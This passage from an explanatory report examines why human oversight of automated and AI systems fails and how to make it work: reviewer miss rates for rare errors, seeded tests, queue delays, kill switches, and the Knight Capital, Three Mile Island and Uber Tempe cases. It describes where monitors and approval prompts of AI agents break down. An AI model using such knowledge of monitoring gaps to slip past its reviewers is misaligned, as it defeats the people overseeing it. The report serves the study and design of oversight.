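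Reviewers in this experiment rejected about 45% of even the clearest recommendations. A manager who saw that rate in a log might have taken it for vigorous oversight, but the rejections did not prevent discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, and that they overrode the fair version partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. Their preferences influenced their choices, but no more with AI than without it.

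Adding a person can therefore make decisions worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes another experiment, in which a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but reduced their accuracy.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Wolfe and colleagues were the first to test it this way. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

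Many real searches are for even rarer things. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players of a phone game about airport security found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to spot.

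*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but how well they could tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because of publication bias, so the true shift could be smaller than the average estimate.

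Wanting more evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The table applies the miss rates from the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, assuming that sensitivity stays constant and that a reviewer used to frequent errors wrongly rejects 7% of correct outputs.

| What the reviewer is used to | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Total mistakes |
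|---|---|---|---|
| Half of outputs are wrong | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| 1% of outputs are wrong | 30 | 75 | 105 |

The reviewer who is used to rare errors misses 23 more of them but wrongly rejects 618 fewer correct outputs. This reviewer does less harm overall unless a missed error is more than about 27 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, as it may well be when the error is a dangerous command or a missed cancer.

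Reviewers may also miss problems because their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, breaks might help more than changing what reviewers expect.

Nearly all the experiments used pictures, so it is unclear how well these results apply to someone checking a benefits decision. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Such feedback mostly confirms there was nothing to find. Officials rarely get this feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the effect in their work.

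### Answering out of habit

When nearly every prompt calls for the same answer, people can give it before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes earlier research on the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare. Letting people correct their last answer removed the effect in easy searches but did not help in difficult ones, which suggests that people in the difficult searches had failed to recognise the target.

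Habit or the rarity of dangerous commands could explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer of them after 50 prompts. A short delay with an "undo" button would help only programmers who notice the danger just after clicking.

Asking people to confirm each answer is an inefficient way to catch slips. When Chen and Howe did this in their first experiment, people changed their answer in only 2.8% of trials, so nearly all the confirmations added a click without changing the answer.

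### Acting on bad information

An attentive person can make the wrong decision if the system displays the wrong information. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode an automatic safety system and made things worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what happened:

1. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down and backup systems started, as designed.
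2. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained away.
3. Another valve, which workers had left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the replacement water. No indicator in the control room showed its position.
4. The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full.
5. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining backup pumps.

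The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The operators had the authority and means to intervene, and they did so promptly. Better indicators would have helped them more than extra vigilance.

The EDPS reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, sometimes recommended unsafe ones. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

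### Lacking authority or fearing the consequences

Some reviewers have no power to act on what they find. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

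Others have the power to intervene but are afraid to use it. The EDPS points out that they may hold back because the system might later turn out to have been right. Overriding a correct recommendation is a visible personal mistake, whereas someone who accepts a wrong one can say that the system recommended it.

Loyalty to an employer can have the same effect without any threat. After their experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. The participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions and the AI's had been right.

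Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. The experiment did not vary what employers wanted, so it doesn't measure how much organisational norms change override rates. But the interviews suggest that telling staff to "use their judgement" is unlikely to be enough if their employer's targets reward something else.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the technology's reputation.

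Three Mile Island is one of Elish's two main examples. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its pilots also shared control with a highly automated system.

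Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation, because designers, managers and regulators had created the conditions the operators worked in. Two well-known accidents can illustrate this pattern but can't show how often it occurs.

An intervention log that records only who did what can create a "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over. At Three Mile Island, such a log would have shown that the operators switched off the pumps, but not that the tank reading had misled them. Similarly, the signature on each of 121,000 insurance denials identifies the doctor but not the manager who set the pace of review.

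A fairer log would also record conditions that the reviewer did not choose:

- how many other cases or alarms were waiting
- which information was missing or wrong
- which targets and instructions applied
- whether the reviewer had asked for help or reported the problem before, and who had received the report

These details would help investigators ask better questions. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants investigators to ask why the system let so many alerts build up, rather than why the controller didn't stop the failure. The details would also make it harder for a careless reviewer to blame the system, because they would show whether the reviewer had enough time and accurate information.

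### Seeded tests as a remedy

Seeded tests can measure how many errors a reviewer catches, and they may also improve the catch rate by making errors seem more common. Many airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this exposes screeners to more threats and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

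Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback increased the number of rare targets found, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Forcing people to answer more slowly was among the failures. Later experiments tested other ways of adding targets:

| Experiment | Targets added | Rare targets found | False alarms |
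|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | Ten bursts of 40 trials, half with targets, among 1,000 ordinary trials | Misses no higher than when targets were common | Rose |
| Becker and colleagues | 50 trials with targets, spread among 150 ordinary ones | Rose from 68.0% to 75.6% | No significant change |
| Chen and Howe | Enough to raise the share of trials with targets from 4% to 44% | Rose | Probably rose |

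Chen and Howe hoped that added targets could replace the second radiologist who reads each mammogram in Australia. In their experiments, one reader with added targets found more than two readers without them, but probably also raised more false alarms. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, was about the same, so they did not recommend a clinical trial. Their participants were not radiologists, and each version had only about seven pairs of first readers or 13 single readers.

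Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a more encouraging result, but only for targets like the added ones. In one of their experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the added targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A benefits office that adds only test cases with missing documents should therefore not expect its officers to get better at spotting mistaken identities.

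The benefit may also fade. Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners did stay sharper in the next set of bags after a set with many threats, but there was only one such set.

Seeding at this rate takes a lot of staff time. In the earlier example, an office reviews 500 cases a day at six minutes each. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, that is ten errors a day. Adding one seeded case for every three real ones, as Becker and colleagues did, would mean 167 extra cases and nearly 17 more hours of work a day. If the catch rate rose by 7.6 percentage points, officers would catch about 0.76 more errors a day, so each additional error caught would take about 22 hours of extra work.

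Seeding a few cases to measure performance takes much less work. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. An organisation must remove its seeded cases before they take effect, or a test at a benefits office could stop someone's payment.

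Feedback also needs care. Becker and colleagues concluded that added targets help because they make targets seem more common, not because of the feedback. Since feedback on every case seems to make people report fewer rare targets, telling officers each time that they were right to accept a recommendation could make them less alert. Falsely telling people that they have missed targets makes them report more, but few organisations could keep deceiving their staff this way.

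### Changing the prompts and the form

**Fewer prompts.** If one in 1,000 prompts is dangerous and software safely removes 950 harmless ones, one in 50 of the remaining prompts is dangerous. People should then be less likely to miss it. Yan's experiment, described earlier, found no such improvement, but it did not test rare dangers, since actions that went beyond the task made up 39% of the prompts in one group and 70% in the other. The drawback of filtering is that nobody sees a dangerous action if the software mistakes it for a harmless one.

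Reviewers can form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, as some radiologists do. The EDPS says this can reduce automation bias and suggests it for work that is not urgent, but gives no figure for the effect. The reviewer has to work through the whole case, so the organisation loses much of the time the system was supposed to save. It may also lose some of the benefit of good advice, since most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have done better to follow the AI than their own judgement. Using this method only on a random sample of cases, as suggested earlier for prisons, would limit both losses.

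**Reasons for accepting.** People may avoid overriding if only overrides need a written explanation. Asking for reasons for acceptances too removes this incentive but takes much more time. Suppose the office's reviewers reject the recommendation in 10 of their 500 daily cases, and each written reason takes 30 seconds. Explaining the rejections takes five minutes a day in total, and explaining the acceptances takes about four hours. Explaining a random tenth of the acceptances would take about 25 minutes, but reviewers should find out which ones they must explain only after they have made their decisions. The form should ask for a specific fact from the file, because otherwise staff can paste "I agree with the recommendation" into every case.

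### Caseload limits and protection for people who stop a system

A caseload limit guarantees reviewers time to read, but they may not use it well. In difficult visual searches, making people take longer did not reduce misses. Becker and colleagues also describe experiments in which software showed people the parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this did not help either. Limits are still necessary where reviewers have only seconds, as some social media moderators do, but they work best alongside measures that give reviewers a reason to look. Most of the cost of limits is for staff, as in the earlier example of 500 cases a day.

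Training can also help. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. Such training lets them practise rejecting outputs before they handle real cases.

People who are afraid to stop a system need protection more than practice. The EDPS argues that operators can use their power only if they don't fear consequences for overriding. An organisation could promise not to punish anyone for stopping a system in good faith, even if the stop proves unnecessary, but it would have to expect many unnecessary stops. Suppose halting an agent costs €1,000 in lost work and the harm it might do would cost €100,000. Halting it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. If staff stop it 50 times when the chance is 2%, they will prevent harm about once, saving €100,000 at a cost of €50,000. The other 49 stops will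 look like mistakes, but reprimanding staff for them would discourage good decisions.

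## When can a person still stop an action in time?

A reviewer who notices an error and feels free to act on it may still be too late. Review latency has four parts, which in the invented benefits office looked like this:

| Part | What happens | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The output enters a reviewer's queue, or a monitor raises an alert | No delay, because every recommendation goes to an officer |
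| Waiting | The case sits until a reviewer opens it | 53 hours |
| Decision | The reviewer works out what to do | 6 minutes |
| Execution | The decision reaches the system and takes effect | 3 hours 54 minutes |

A person can prevent the effect only if

detection + waiting + decision + execution < intervention window.

In the benefits office, the delays added up to 57 hours and the window was 69 hours, so the rejection took effect with 12 hours to spare. Most of the delay was time spent waiting for review, so more reviewers or a better-ordered queue would have helped. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, most of the delay came after a person had started looking into it, so extra reviewers might have made little difference.

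Some harm happens all at once, such as a deleted database or a missed rent payment. Missing the window by a minute is then as bad as missing it by a day. Other harm accumulates while the system runs, and the loss is roughly

loss ≈ harm per minute × latency in minutes.

If an agent sends 100 wrong emails a minute, stopping it after ten minutes leaves 1,000 wrong emails, and stopping it after five leaves 500. Nobody can recall the emails already sent, but stopping the agent a minute sooner prevents another 100. This calculation assumes a steady rate, whereas real faults may speed up or slow down.

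### Why waiting times grow so suddenly

Waiting doesn't grow in proportion to the workload. The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from a case's arrival to the reviewer's decision:

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour, and λ is the number that arrive. *W* includes both waiting and handling. In the same model, the share of cases that take longer than *t* hours is exp(−(μ − λ)*t*). For a reviewer who can handle ten cases an hour, the results are:

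| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Cases that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 90% |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals an hour adds 19% to the workload but quadruples the time, because a busy reviewer has little spare capacity to clear a backlog. If ten extra cases arrive at once, a reviewer who can handle 10 an hour clears them in about five hours when 8 an hour normally arrive, but needs about 20 hours when 9.5 do.

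Some reviews can come too late even when the average time to a decision is shorter than the intervention window. At 8 arrivals an hour, the average is 30 minutes, but with a one-hour window about one case in seven would still be decided too late. To decide 95% of cases within an hour, this reviewer could take only about seven an hour and would be idle 30% of the time. Managers who want reviewers to be busy all day therefore have to accept some late reviews.

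The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival and never speeds up or takes a break. It also assumes cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, handling times vary widely, and no case leaves the queue undecided. If every case took exactly six minutes, the average at 9.5 arrivals an hour would be about 63 minutes instead of two hours. If errors cluster, for instance after a faulty update, waits are longer. When arrivals exceed capacity, the formula no longer applies and the backlog grows.

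Cases take much less time when reviewers share a queue. In the earlier staffing example, nine reviewers would be busy 93% of the time with 500 cases a day. If each had a separate queue, the average case would take 81 minutes. If all nine shared one queue, it would take about 13 minutes, according to the standard version of the formula for several reviewers.

Putting urgent cases first also helps. Suppose a tenth of the 9.5 cases that arrive each hour have a short window, and the single reviewer drops everything else when one comes in. The average urgent case then takes under 7 minutes instead of two hours, while the others take about 13 minutes longer. This works only if a person or the software can tell which cases are urgent.

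Reviewers often speed up when a queue grows. The queue may then stay short because they are reading less, so waiting times need to be checked against how long reviewers spend on each case.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at the American trading firm Knight Capital lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The software traded by fixed rules and did not use machine learning. But it acted faster than Knight's staff could work out what was wrong, and someone overseeing a fast AI agent has the same difficulty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

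Knight had written new code for its order router, the software that sends orders to stock exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. The new code reused an on/off setting that had activated an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting still started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. The router produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

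Knight could have prevented the whole loss. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first email arrived about 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30 and the faulty trading began. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, senior staff quickly saw large positions building up in one account. They then spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. The account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't easily tell where the large ones came from. The main monitoring screen lagged at high volumes and didn't display the firm's limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already.

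Rolling back is useful only if the earlier version is safe. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made the problem worse because orders on those servers then activated Power Peg too.

Knight had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, and the SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If they had disconnected the router after five minutes and looked for the cause later, Knight would have lost about $51 million, assuming the average rate of loss. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could exit its unwanted positions.

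### Limits that act before a person does

Knight accumulated positions worth about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. Even alert staff could not have kept the account within its $2 million limit at that speed; only an automatic limit could have. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but it had not connected this account's limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace, even an automatic limit of $100 million for the whole firm would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds.

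Automatic limits sometimes stop legitimate activity. The faster harm accumulates, the more of these false stops are acceptable. When faulty trading loses $10 million a minute, a stop that loses $100,000 of business is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing one minute of that trading.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A trader can't override a hard block without a thorough review of the limit, and any change to the limit should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, and the trader may override it.

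Soft blocks, which the user can override, have the same weakness as approval prompts. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's UK trading company meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the company's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* describes a single pop-up with 711 alerts, of which 18 were visible at a time. Sixty-five were hard blocks, but the trader could override the other 646 without looking at them. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped all of it, but Citigroup had none.

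Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, less than 1% of the amount that reached the algorithm. The algorithm was designed to spread sales over the rest of the day, which probably limited the loss by leaving more time to intervene. ESMA recommends making soft blocks harder to click through by requiring traders to take an active step, such as re-entering the order details. That slows down every legitimate order that triggers a warning.

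Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading after large price moves. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports that South Korea's Kospi and Kosdaq markets stopped for 20 minutes on 15 October 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* describes two halts in South Korea during a sell-off in AI and technology shares. A full halt delays everyone, including investors with ordinary reasons to trade, while a narrower pause delays fewer trades. EconoTimes' *Korea Exchange Pauses Program Buy Orders as KOSPI 200 Futures Rise 5%* (2026) reports that the exchange blocked only purchases by trading programs, for five minutes, and left the rest of the market open.

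An automatic limit catches only what it measures. Knight's router capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened. Slow errors may never trip a limit on speed or size. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record that financial and technology specialists who advise on AI in British finance were concerned about this. They thought related errors could spread gradually across firms and become apparent only when someone compares the firms.

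### Holds, staged releases and default stops

A hold delays an irreversible action to give people more time. Suppose the officer in the benefits office had clicked "Reject recommendation" at 18:10 on Wednesday, just after the daily transfer. The rejection would have waited for Thursday's transfer, bringing the total to 81 hours, 12 more than the 69-hour window allowed. Holding the payment file for a day would have left enough time, but the office would also have paid every claimant a day late, which is the kind of harm the officer was trying to prevent. It would be better to hold the suspension and keep paying until an officer confirms that payments should stop. The office would then pay some people who aren't entitled to the money, and might struggle to get it back.

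Staged release limits how much of a system a faulty update can affect. If a company first applies an update to 1% of its work for a day, a fault that appears that day affects 1% of cases instead of all of them. Staged release also delays good updates, including those that fix dangerous faults, and a small first stage can easily miss rare errors. If an update spoils one output in 10,000 and the first stage produces 1,000 outputs, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them is wrong.

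Knight released its code in stages, starting on 27 July, but the trading programme that used it began on 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't show what would happen when real orders arrived. The SEC noted that a simple second check of the servers could have found the one Knight had missed. It would have delayed the release slightly without stopping any legitimate orders.

Stopping by default means that a proposed action doesn't go ahead if nobody answers. Claude Code's auto mode does this when its automated reviewer keeps blocking an agent and there is no user to ask, and access tokens that expire unless someone renews them apply the same principle to credentials. The cost depends largely on staffing. Suppose that each request must get an answer within an hour, that 2% of proposed actions are harmful, and that the reviewer catches every harmful one reviewed in time. The queue model then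 gives these results for every 1,000 requests:

| Arrivals per hour | Requests with no answer in time | Harmful actions if the system continues | Harmless actions delayed if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 8 | 135 | 3 | 133 |
| 9 | 368 | 7 | 361 |

In each row, stopping is the better default if a harmful action is more than 49 times as bad as a needless delay. Hardly anyone would notice this default at 5 arrivals an hour, but at 9 an hour it holds up over a third of harmless actions, and the organisation will be tempted to turn it off.

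Stopping also has to be safe. A driverless car that stops in traffic to wait for remote help may create a new danger. Members of the same advisory group worried that a kill switch for a faulty system could also hold up payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. For such systems, a safer default might be to block new actions and let those under way finish.

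### Kill switches in trading rules

American rules rely mainly on automatic limits. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule that Knight broke. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous or duplicated. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

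EU law requires trading firms to have a kill switch. *Article 12 Kill functionality*, as reproduced in Better Regulation's legal database, says a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The UK has kept the same wording in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, which also requires firms to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm might have to cancel everything to stop one faulty algorithm. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders at once, though the firm doesn't need a single button.

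Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades. At Knight, it would have left the firm with billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and staff would still have had to stop the router from sending new orders.

Trading venues provide a backup. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, the UK copy of an EU rule, requires venues to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

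In its 2026 briefing, ESMA addresses the kind of fault that Knight had. It says firms should check the running total of the small orders an algorithm sends against the size of the original order, so that a loop can't keep buying. ESMA also expects firms that outsource trading software to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. It asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from advanced AI, which often lead to trades with no human intervention.

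Firms that have these controls do not always maintain them well. A 2024 review by EU regulators found that most firms had built limits into their trading, but that practices were "not always robust". The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered a sample of firms that trade with their own money. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, lists unclear ownership of controls and inconsistent testing records among the weaknesses. If nobody is sure who owns a control, staff may lose minutes in an emergency finding someone who can use it.

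The recent Korean halts are evidence that exchanges use their circuit breakers, but they do not show how often trading firms use their own kill switches. ESMA expects firms to count how often their pre-trade limits trigger. Publishing the totals would help, but someone would also need to check which stops were justified.

AI agents could leave people even less time. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Breeden called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action, and raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers for faulty AI models.

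At their June meeting, the specialists discussed a four-step response to AI failures: identify the type of failure, detect its signs, gather the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis, and contain it with controls prepared in advance. For a fault like Knight's, containment should come before diagnosis, because Knight lost about $10 million for each minute spent looking for the cause. If using the kill switch could block payments across the financial system, a few minutes of diagnosis may be worth the extra loss.

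## How do people intervene in driverless cars, and how fast?

Companies testing self-driving cars employ safety drivers to take over when the software makes a mistake. A safety driver may have two to four seconds to act, compared with the 45 minutes Knight's staff had to disconnect a faulty trading system. A car without a safety driver can send a question to a remote assistant, who views the scene on a screen and usually replies within seconds. If faults keep recurring, the company or a regulator can withdraw cars from some or all roads, which takes days.

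### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator in the driver's seat had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

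| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian but classifies them as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
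| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The software recognised an emergency almost a second after the last chance to stop the car. Until then, it had kept reclassifying the pedestrian, each time discarding the record of where they had been. Uber had programmed the software to pause for one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and the operator got no warning when the pause began. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

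This design relied on the operator, who was streaming a television show and spent 34% of the driving time looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. Uber could check its operators' behavior afterwards but rarely did, and it had removed the second operator from its cars. The operator only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because they had enough control to prevent the death.

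### How long drivers take to respond

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues analysed 129 studies of how long people take to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a hazard. They also describe an earlier review of 25 studies, in which takeover times ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds and averaged 2.96 seconds.

If Uber's software had sounded the alert as soon as it recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, even the fastest takeover time in that review would have left the operator only 0.06 seconds to brake. An alert at the first detection might have been just early enough, because taking over would have needed about 3 seconds and stopping the car another 2.1, or 5.1 of the 5.6 seconds available. But software that sounded an alarm for every unidentified object near the road would mostly produce false alarms, and operators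 would learn to ignore them, as doctors do with drug warnings.

Drivers can respond faster than the three-second average when they have less time. In studies that gave them 3 seconds before the hazard, they took 1.14 seconds on average, and in studies that gave them 7 seconds, they took 3.04. Zhang and colleagues found that people responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and if the alert was a sound or vibration. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed them down. Response times also varied more where the average was longer, so a design that allows only for the average driver leaves many others without enough time.

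Drivers who take over quickly may also do it poorly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover times were about 65% shorter with alerts. But shorter times were also associated with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. Urgency was associated with faster responses in Zhang and colleagues' analysis but slower ones in the other review.

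Nearly all of the studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed used simulators, where drivers may well expect something to happen. The Tempe operator, by contrast, had completed the same loop 73 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control three seconds after the software warned that it was disengaging. The operator apparently had no difficulty responding to an alert, but failed to notice a hazard that came without one.

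### Why disengagements per mile mislead

California, where many companies test driverless cars, has long published a count of interventions by safety drivers. A "disengagement" is a switch out of autonomous mode. The annual report from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lists the times a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concerns, according to the DMV's release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The release covers more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

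It is tempting to divide miles by disengagements and rank companies by the result. An invented example shows why this fails. Each company drives 100,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the software | 10 | 12 |
| Errors the safety drivers caught | 10 | 10 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 90 | 10 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 5,000 |

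Company B looks five times as good, even though its software made more dangerous errors and its drivers missed two of them. A company can also improve its figure by testing on quiet roads or by discouraging drivers from taking over. The figure has the same flaw as an override rate, because it depends on both the quality of the software and the caution of the person checking it.

California has now dropped the measure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says that the old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, and that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The new rules require companies to report a test driver's takeover only if it follows a system failure that keeps the software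 from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking and immobilised cars, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

The narrower definition excludes most of Company A's 90 precautionary takeovers, but it may also exclude important ones. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash. If an alert operator had steered around the pedestrian, the company might have classified the event as a mistake by working software and not reported the takeover. Hard-braking data would capture some of these takeovers, but not those where the driver only steered.

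### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Disengagement counts are also of little use for cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the best-known American robotaxi service, relies on remote assistants, who can't steer or brake. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends them a question or a request for a suggested path, and it stays in control of the car while it waits.

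Waymo described the work of its remote assistants in a letter of 17 February 2026, published in *Company Responses to RAO Letter* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026; RAO stands for remote assistance operator). About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Half of the assistants are in the United States and half are in the Philippines. They reply in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they spend looking. The software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

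Waymo refused to disclose how often its cars ask for help, as did the other companies. In the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the senator's staff report that all seven companies they questioned withheld this figure. Waymo's staffing does at least set an upper limit on the amount of human help. Seventy people around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the company provides over 400,000 trips a week. Assistants can therefore spend at most

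11,760 × 3,600 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 106 seconds

on the average trip. The true figure must be lower, because assistants have idle time and some of them deal with collisions and the police. A limit of 106 seconds rules out continuous supervision, but it leaves room for several short questions on every trip.

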